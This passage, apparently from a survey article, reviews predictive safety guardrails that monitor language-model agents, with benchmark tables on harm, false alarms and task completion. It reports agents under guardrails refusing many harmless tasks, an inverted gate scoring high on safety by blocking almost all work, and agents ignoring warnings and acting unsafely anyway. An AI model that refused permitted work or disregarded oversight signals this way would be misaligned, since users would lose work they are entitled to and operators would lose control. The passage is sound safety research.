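| Vanguard | 5.4% | 8.8% | 7.5% |
| Vanguard with the true future | 4.1% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

On LPS-Bench, most of the improvement came from having any guard at all. Qwen3-8B, a general language model without Vanguard's training, lowered the harm rate from 84.2% to 32.3% when it checked each step. Vanguard trained without prediction lowered it to 21.1%, and training with prediction cut that by about two thirds. Even when given the true future, the model failed in about 5% of cases, so some of its errors come from judgment rather than prediction.

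Vanguard was less effective early in a run. On LPS-Bench, harm occurred in 49.8% of cases when Vanguard could observe only the first quarter of each run, 27.9% when it could observe half, and 15.1% when it could observe three quarters. Qwen3Guard, a guard model that makes no predictions, did better with only the first quarter, with harm in 33.2% of cases. Xiong and colleagues explain that evidence of a planning mistake often appears late.

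### Stopping the agent or steering it

A guardrail also has to do something when it predicts harm. SeerGuard ends the task. Yu and colleagues tested this on 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk phone tasks and reported weighted scores. Solving their formulas for the underlying rates gives these figures, without and then with SeerGuard:

| Agent | High-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks refused |
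|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 92% → 65% | 1% → 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% → 16% | 93% → 69% | 0% → 26% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% → 13% | 42% → 34% | 0% → 17% |

SeerGuard prevented about two thirds of the harmful completions, but the agents then refused roughly a fifth of the harmless tasks. With the Qwen agent, screening the user's request would have lowered harmful completions only from 43% to 38%, while checking the actions alone lowered them to 13%. The small effect of screening requests is unsurprising, since only 14 of the 150 high-risk requests looked dangerous in themselves.

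Yu and colleagues also tested the original language model, before their training, as the guardrail. With it, the Qwen agent completed 14% of high-risk tasks, almost the same as with SeerGuard, but refused 29% of low-risk tasks, compared with 17% with SeerGuard. The training therefore mainly reduced false alarms.

SafeMCP is designed to remove only the dangerous tools so that the agent can keep working. On ToolEmu, a benchmark with simulated tools, it raised the safety score of an agent based on GPT-4o from 0.42 to 0.99, while the agent's usefulness score fell only from 0.25 to 0.22. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, safety rose from 0.63 to 0.94 and usefulness fell from 0.54 to 0.42. The guardrail's training data used tools from ToolEmu, so its predictions may be more accurate there than elsewhere. Wang and colleagues list transfer to new domains without extensive local data as an open problem.

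### A running risk estimate in place of words

Writing predictions slows SeerGuard, which needs about 1.7 seconds and 3,400 tokens per action. The average task still took slightly less time with SeerGuard because it ended some tasks early. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written prediction with a small recurrent network. Like DreamerV3, the network updates a compact memory of the run at each step instead of rereading the whole history.

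For each proposed action, the network predicts the next latent state and calculates two scores. One estimates whether the action would cause harm immediately, and the other whether the run is heading towards harm. In training, the target for the second score, in a state *k* steps before the first harmful action, is

*e^(−(k − 1)/ρ)*

where ρ sets how quickly the target fades. If ρ were 3, the target would be 1 one step before the harmful action, 0.72 two steps before and 0.51 three steps before. Beyond a fixed number of steps it is zero. This has the same effect as the discount factor of a safety critic, so DreamGuard works much like a critic with a one-step world model.

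Lin and colleagues set the alarm threshold from runs known to be safe. They take the highest risk score in each run and sort these scores from lowest to highest. With 99 safe runs and a permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th score.

DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per action. The table compares it with SafePred, using results from Lin and colleagues' own tests. They trained DreamGuard and set its thresholds on separate runs from the SafetyDrift data, in which risk builds up over several steps, and kept the same thresholds for the other benchmarks.

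| Benchmark | DreamGuard: unsafe runs detected | DreamGuard: false alarms | SafePred: unsafe runs detected | SafePred: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard intervened an average of 3.6 steps before the first harmful action. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. If so, one more false alarm would have doubled the false-alarm rate. On AgentDojo, which has different tasks, DreamGuard raised false alarms in almost three in ten safe runs. Lin and colleagues recommend resetting the thresholds with data from each new setting.

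Predicting the next state did help DreamGuard. When Lin and colleagues scored the current state instead, the false alarm rate on ASSE-Security rose from 9.8% to 25.4%. But like a safety critic, DreamGuard gives an operator only scores to inspect.

### Calculating the probability of harm

*ProbGuard*, earlier called Pro2Guard, is closer to the classical methods. A designer chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on, whether a household agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is one state, and ProbGuard uses recorded runs to estimate how often one state leads to another. In one example, 31 of the 184 moves from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to a state with the stove on, a probability of about 17%.

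Some possible moves never appear in the records. To avoid treating them as impossible, the program adds 1 to the count of every move the designer considers possible. If a state has four possible successors and 30 recorded visits, a move that never occurred gets a probability of 1/34, or about 3%.

The result is a Markov chain, which is a Markov decision process with the agent's choices built into the probabilities. The monitor can calculate the risk over all paths through the chain, however long. Suppose the stove is on, the agent is away, and the next step brings harm with probability 0.1, permanent safety with probability 0.6 and no change with probability 0.3. The risk *x* then satisfies *x = 0.1 + 0.3x*, so *x* is about 0.14. This is a policy risk, because the recorded runs reflect how the agent behaves. The monitor can calculate the risk of every state in advance and look it up in less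 than 50 milliseconds.

The table gives the results for a household agent based on GPT-4o-mini. When the probability of staying safe falls below a limit, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its instructions.

| Response | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

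A warning preserved most of the agent's usefulness but prevented less harm than stopping the agent. In a separate test with self-driving software that does not use a language model, the monitor predicted one collision 38.7 seconds ahead, but at that setting it also raised an alarm on every safe run. At the setting with no false alarms, its alarms came 0.01 to 15.8 seconds before the violation.

The experiments used 30 recorded runs for each household task. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the probabilities are within 0.1 of the true values, the researchers would have needed between 530 and 100,000 runs. No number of runs would make up for a fact the designer left out. For example, if the designer omitted whether the logs still exist, a computer with logs and one without them would be the same state in the chain.

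Control theory offers a way to check whether harm is still avoidable. The designer defines a safety margin *m(s)* that falls below zero when harm occurs. In a world without chance, the value of a state is then

*V(s) = min( m(s), the highest V(s′) that any action can reach )*

which is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it behaves as safely as possible. Suppose a shopping agent with 100 dollars and no further income considers a subscription that costs 30 dollars a month for four months and cannot be cancelled. The balance stays positive at first, but *V* is already −20 after the agent signs up, so the guardrail rejects the action.

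Reinforcement learning can train one network to estimate *V* and another to choose safer actions. In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), Pandya and colleagues applied this approach to simulated driving and online shopping. Their guardrail replaces a risky action with a safe one instead of refusing to act. They report that it steered language-model agents away from collisions and bankruptcy while preserving their performance. Like a safety critic, the guardrail learns about distant harm in training and does not search at run time.

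### One future or many?

| Design | What it predicts | How far ahead | Futures examined per proposed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafePred | The next screen and the effect on the task, in words | The rest of the task, without the steps in between | One |
| SafeMCP | The next state and the tools that would be dangerous there | Two actions | One |
| JANUS | A summary of the rest of the run | The rest of the run | One, but several in training |
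| SeerGuard | The next screen, in words | One action | One |
| DreamGuard | The next latent state and two risk scores | One action, plus a learned estimate of later risk | One |
| ProbGuard | The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state | No limit | All paths in its Markov chain |
| Control-theoretic guardrail | The smallest future safety margin | No limit | None, since it uses a learned estimate |

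None of these guardrails searches a tree of possible futures at run time. SafePred can compare several proposed actions, but it generates only one future for each. ProbGuard accounts for many futures by calculation, which is possible because its chain has few states.

Computation is one obstacle to a wider search. A tree with three possible actions at each of three steps needs 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 predictions, which would take over a minute for every action at SeerGuard's speed. DreamGuard's network could make 39 predictions in about a second, but it cannot suggest the later actions. To estimate policy risk with rollouts, a guardrail would have to run the agent itself inside the predicted world, and each imagined step would add another call to a large language model.

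So far, the evidence for these designs comes from tests on benchmarks and in simulators. None of the papers describes a guardrail in everyday use, not even the SeerGuard paper, which comes from a company laboratory, JIUTIAN Research.

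## Do predicted consequences make language-model agents safer?

Papers on predictive guardrails mostly report end results, such as how often harm occurred with and without the guardrail. Good results don't show that the predictions were right, because a guardrail can also prevent violations by keeping the agent from doing much. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore tested how accurate the predictions are and whether their content affects what the agent does.

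### Optional advice and an enforced gate

Each agent ran under three conditions. In the first, it had no outside predictions. In the second, it could query a predictor about a planned action and was free to ignore the prediction. In the third, a gate checked the agent's actions, blocked those with a high predicted risk, and returned the prediction so that the agent could revise its plan. The gate also checked the revision. The gate's design follows SafePred, and the predictor was normally the same language model as the agent.

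The first set of tasks came from HarnessAudit, a benchmark of 210 tasks in fields such as finance, healthcare and software engineering (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*). The requests are harmless, but an agent breaks the rules if it uses a forbidden tool, opens the wrong record or passes on private information while carrying them out. The safety score starts at 100 and falls with each violation. The completion score, also out of 100, gives partial credit.

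| Agent | Safety: no prediction | Safety: advice | Safety: gate | Completion: no prediction | Completion: advice | Completion: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 | 73.40 | 85.10 | 83.63 | 84.42 | 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 | 70.12 | 72.20 | 88.07 | 88.21 | 88.16 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 | 62.54 | 74.50 | 85.69 | 84.22 | 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51 | 75.12 | 78.29 | 89.81 | 83.31 | 85.15 |

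The gate raised safety for all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. Optional advice raised it for two agents and lowered it for the other two. The gate lowered completion by about 8 points for GLM and about 5 for GPT, but made little difference to the other two agents.

Some of these changes may be due to chance. Qwen's safety score without predictions was 76.81, 77.40 and 78.79 in three baselines, a spread of about 2 points. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points is only slightly larger than that spread, while Qwen's 8.3 and GLM's 10.1 are much larger. Qwen's gain fell to 2.7 points when Gemini was used as the predictor instead, and to 3.7 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

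Liu and colleagues score agents by multiplying safety by a measure of performance that consists mostly of task completion, so an agent that does nothing scores badly. Zhao and colleagues do not report this product. A rough version calculated from their averages, without a component for stability, increases with the gate from 64 to 71 for Qwen, from 55 to 58 for GLM, and by about 2 points for each of the other models. By this measure, the gain in safety on HarnessAudit outweighed the drop in performance.

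### Mixed results on household tasks

The second set of tasks, *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), has 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 safety risks. For example, the agent must wipe a stained plate before putting an apple on it. Wiping the plate afterwards leaves the kitchen looking the same but counts as unsafe. The table shows how often the agent completed the task and passed every safety check, followed by how often it completed the task regardless of safety.

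| Agent | Safe success: no prediction | Safe success: advice | Safe success: gate | Any success: no prediction | Any success: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22.98% | 24.22% | 22.36% | 77.64% | 77.64% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.38% | 20.00% | 32.98% | 96.18% | 92.55% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.29% | 28.86% | 21.15% | 98.68% | 94.23% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.50% | 22.00% | 26.00% | 97.50% | 94.00% |

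With the gate, safe success rose for Gemini and fell for the other three models. Qwen's fall amounts to a single scenario. GPT's fall of 1.5 points could also be noise. Its safe success was 5.5 points lower when it could ask for advice, but it never asked, so the predictions can't have caused that larger drop.

It is also uncertain whether the gate helped Gemini, even though its rate of safe successes rose. The reported percentages are consistent with 32 safe successes in 157 scored runs without the gate and 31 in 94 with it. If those are the real counts, the rate rose because fewer runs were scored.

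The results are probably weak partly because about three quarters of the risks in IS-Bench require a precaution after the risky step, such as turning off the stove after cooking. A gate can block a dangerous action, but if the agent forgets a precaution, the gate can only suggest it.

Lu and colleagues found a similar trade-off without a predictor. Telling agents to list the risks before planning improved safety by an average of 9.3% but reduced task success by 9.4%. With this instruction, Qwen2.5-VL-72B met 67.9% of the safety requirements it triggered, up from 42.0%, but completed 49.1% of tasks, down from 66.5%. As a result, the share of tasks it completed safely rose only from 27.3% to 29.8%.

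The gate also needed far more computation. Average token use per task rose from about 135,000 to 850,000 on HarnessAudit (6.31 times the baseline) and from 45,000 to 141,000 on IS-Bench (3.15 times). In SafePred's own tests, the increase was only 1.9 times.

### High accuracy can hide missed risks

To test the predictions separately, Zhao and colleagues gave seven language models the first part of a recorded run and the agent's next action. Each model had to judge whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a rule. The judged action could be up to six actions ahead on HarnessAudit and three on IS-Bench, counting the next action as the first.

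Several models were right about most actions but missed many of the risky ones. An example with 1,000 actions, 50 of them risky, shows how this happens. Recall is the share of risky actions that the predictor flags, and precision is the share of its warnings that are correct.

| Predictor | Risky actions flagged | Safe actions flagged | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warns | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 95.0% | 0% | – |
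| Warns rarely | 15 of 50 | 10 of 950 | 95.5% | 30% | 60% |
| Warns often | 40 of 50 | 100 of 950 | 89.0% | 80% | 29% |

A developer who chose a predictor by accuracy would pick one that misses 35 of the 50 risky actions. The least accurate predictor misses only 10, but it raises 100 false alarms.

Recall often fell after the first action, though for some models it recovered at longer horizons. Qwen-AgentWorld, a language model trained to simulate environments for agents, had comparatively steady recall on HarnessAudit when it judged later actions directly. Access to the task's rules could also improve recall.

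The test may understate how useful these predictions are to a guardrail. If a model correctly predicts a data leak but places it one action too early, the test counts two errors, a false alarm and a missed risk. A guardrail usually has to predict only whether the current action leads to a leak, not exactly when.

### When language models predict environments well

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *From Word to World* that prediction quality depends heavily on the environment and on training. They asked language models to predict the next state in five text environments, and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real state exactly. The table compares the best result from a general model given three examples with the result from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model trained on at least tens of thousands of recorded runs.

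| Environment | Best general model | Small trained model |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld, science experiments | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld, text adventures | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop, online shopping | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench, software tools | 0.0% | 48.9% |

Li and colleagues also had agents complete whole tasks inside the trained model, then replayed their actions in the real environment. In the first three environments, the replayed actions succeeded at least 91% as often as agents that worked in the real environment. In WebShop the figure was 67%, because the model could not predict which products a search would return. When the simulation started from real search results, the figure for GPT-4o rose from 56% to nearly 100%. Similarly, a guardrail could simulate only the purchase and let the agent run harmless searches in the real environment.

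The training runs also need to include mistakes. A model trained on GPT-4o's behaviour alone worked poorly for GPT-4o-mini, a weaker agent whose actions were often unlike those in the data. In SciWorld, GPT-4o-mini's replayed actions succeeded 49% as often as its real runs. Training on the same number of runs from four agents raised this to 81%. A guardrail trained only on a competent agent's runs would have the same weakness.

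A description of the next screen can also leave out what the agent needs. *Computer-Using World Model* describes a system trained to predict changes in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The researchers showed agents either the real next screen or the trained system's description of it, then compared their choices. GPT-4.1-mini chose the same action in both cases 56% of the time, and Gemini-2.0-Flash did so 47% of the time.

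Outcomes are harder to predict when they depend on other people. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested language models on the board game *Diplomacy*, in which all players move at once. When a model did not know the opponents' moves, plans looked more successful in its simulation than they were in the real game. Giving the model more plans to choose from increased the predicted benefit but not the real one.

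This is a general problem with picking the best of several estimates. Suppose ten actions each carry a 10% risk, and the guardrail's estimates are typically off by 3 percentage points in either direction. The lowest of the ten estimates averages about 5.4%, so the chosen action looks about half as risky as it is. Repeated revision can cause the same problem at a gate. If the gate misses 20% of unsafe actions and the agent proposes three unsafe versions, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, assuming independent errors.

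### What happened when the predictions were wrong on purpose

If a guardrail works because of what it predicts, spoiling the predictions should remove the benefit. Zhao and colleagues tested this by altering the gate's predictions on HarnessAudit in several ways. The table shows three of the tests with Qwen.

| Condition | Which actions the gate blocks | Text the agent receives | Safety | Completion |
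|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | None | None | 76.81 | 83.63 |
| Normal gate | Those predicted to be risky | Reasons and advice | 85.10 | 82.41 |
| Irrelevant text | Those predicted to be risky | Unrelated sentences | 88.56 | 71.92 |
| Inverted prediction | Those predicted to be safe | Reversed reasons and advice | 90.13 | 13.67 |
| Sandbox test | Those that break a rule when tested | Results of the test | 84.71 | 78.30 |

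When irrelevant text replaced the explanation, the agent was safer than with the normal gate but completed less of its work. The gate still used the original risk judgement. This suggests that blocking makes the agent safer, while the explanation helps it find another way to do the task.

The inverted gate blocked the actions that the predictor rated safe and allowed those it rated risky. It still got the highest safety score, because an agent that can hardly act has few chances to break a rule. The effect was even stronger for Gemini, which scored 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. A high safety score is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail predicts well unless the agent also completes its tasks.

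With the normal gate, Qwen gained 8.3 points of safety and lost only 1.2 points of completion, so the gate did more than stop the agent from working. But some of the safety gain could come from blocking in general, for example because an agent is more careful after a rejection. A gate that blocks the same number of actions at random would help test this, but Zhao and colleagues did not include one.

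In the sandbox test, the system ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the result against the available safety rules. This gave the gate real outcomes instead of predictions. Violations still occurred, partly because the sandbox tested one action at a time and could not reveal harm that came several actions later.

Real outcomes helped Gemini considerably, though. Its safety score rose from 72.20 with the normal gate to 82.38 with the sandbox, and its completion score rose slightly. Qwen and GLM had slightly lower safety scores with the sandbox than with ordinary predictions. Removing the explanation, damaging it or replacing it with irrelevant text lowered both of Gemini's scores, so the content of the feedback mattered for that model.

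### Agents often make poor use of good predictions

A correct prediction improves safety only if it changes what the agent does. When consulting the predictor was optional, the four agents did so in 25% to 47% of HarnessAudit runs and at most 16% of household runs. On HarnessAudit, they usually changed their next action after consulting it, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe actions was between 0% and 20%.

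Zhao and colleagues' case studies show some of the ways this goes wrong. In one, an agent requested a risk check on a compliance report before filing it, received a score of zero, and filed the report unchanged. The benchmark then recorded an access violation. In another, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and returned advice to switch off the strip, which the simulator did not allow. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor's output still described the strip as live, but its risk estimate fell to 0.45, below the limit of 0.7. The gate let the agent pour, and the run failed both the safety check and the task.

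In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) removed prediction errors from four tasks, including Sokoban and a frozen lake with holes, by letting agents try any action in an exact copy of the environment before taking it. Of nine models, six succeeded less often on average with the copy than without it, one did equally well, and two did slightly better.

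Most of the agents used the copy in well under two thirds of tasks. GPT-5 used it in 21% of tasks. Its average success rate rose from 47% to 48%, and its success rate on the frozen lake rose from 77% to 89%. Llama-4-Maverick used the copy in nearly every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Agents commonly repeated the same simulations without making progress or misread the results. Requiring them to simulate before acting made results even worse.

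Part of the loss may come from the published procedure, which counts every simulated action against the agent's step limit, so frequent simulation leaves fewer steps for the task. The study also measured success rather than safety. Still, it shows that giving an agent a perfect simulator is very different from having a monitor search that simulator and enforce the result, as the Atari shield does.

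*Bellman Language Models* (2026) compares planning from predicted outcomes with choosing moves directly, using a small simulated world with 46 states. For the planning approach, a language model estimated how likely each outcome of each move was, and a standard algorithm used those estimates to calculate the best move in every state. The resulting plan took 29.94 minutes per task, the same as a plan based on the true probabilities. When a language model chose the moves itself, the task took 32.96 minutes with quick judgements and 32.21 minutes with more reasoning, although an earlier model made the choices with more reasoning. The test is easy for prediction because Claude both wrote the simulated world and estimated the probabilities.

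The result suggests that a guardrail could get probabilities from a language model and then calculate the decision from them. A gate with a fixed limit is a simple version of this, which may be why it improved safety on HarnessAudit more reliably than advice did.

### The case for predictive guardrails

Designers of predictive guardrails can reply that Zhao and colleagues tested only one kind, a SafePred-style gate with general-purpose language models as predictors. In SafePred's tests, small predictors without special training had already been too cautious.

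The strongest evidence for training comes from JANUS, whose guard model learns to make predictions that lead to correct verdicts. Across three benchmarks, the average rate of harm was 14.9% with a guard trained without predictions, 25.4% when Xiong and colleagues trained prediction and judgement separately, and 7.2% when they trained the two together. Predictions therefore made the guard worse unless it had learned to use them, which supports both Zhao and colleagues' diagnosis and the designers' reply.

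Predictions also helped the JANUS guard avoid false alarms. When Xiong and colleagues switched off the predictions at run time, agents completed 55.7% of harmless AgentDojo tasks instead of 68.0%. Part of this drop may have come from the change in the guard's input, since it had always received a prediction during training.

SafePred's results also fit the experiment with irrelevant text. When Chen and colleagues removed the explanation of predicted risks, the agent still followed the rules in all 44 long-term tasks but completed only 7 of them, compared with 11 for the full system. This gives designers a reason to keep the explanation, since people will probably switch off a guardrail that makes an agent useless.

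A second reply is that the two benchmarks are a poor test of foresight. Most violations in HarnessAudit involve accessing records or passing information between agents, which a guardrail can often recognise from the action itself. IS-Bench tasks take only 2 to 15 steps, and many of the risks come from leaving out a precaution. Neither benchmark focuses on delayed unsafe actions, where prediction should have the greatest advantage, so the results don't show whether it helps with delayed harm.

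Prediction has worked well for the narrower job of checking an irreversible action before an agent takes it. In WebShop, a purchase irreversibly ends the task. Li and colleagues had agents first simulate the purchase in a trained world model and go ahead only if the model predicted success. With at most two such checks, the success rate rose for all seven agents, including from 29.4% to 32.4% for GPT-4o and from 51.0% to 53.3% for GPT-5. With up to 50 checks, GPT-4o improved further, to 36.7%, but GPT-5 reached only 51.5%. These checks tested whether the agent bought the right product, not whether it avoided harm. But they used a predictor trained on the environment, and a single, clearly defined prediction determined whether the agent could take the irreversible action.
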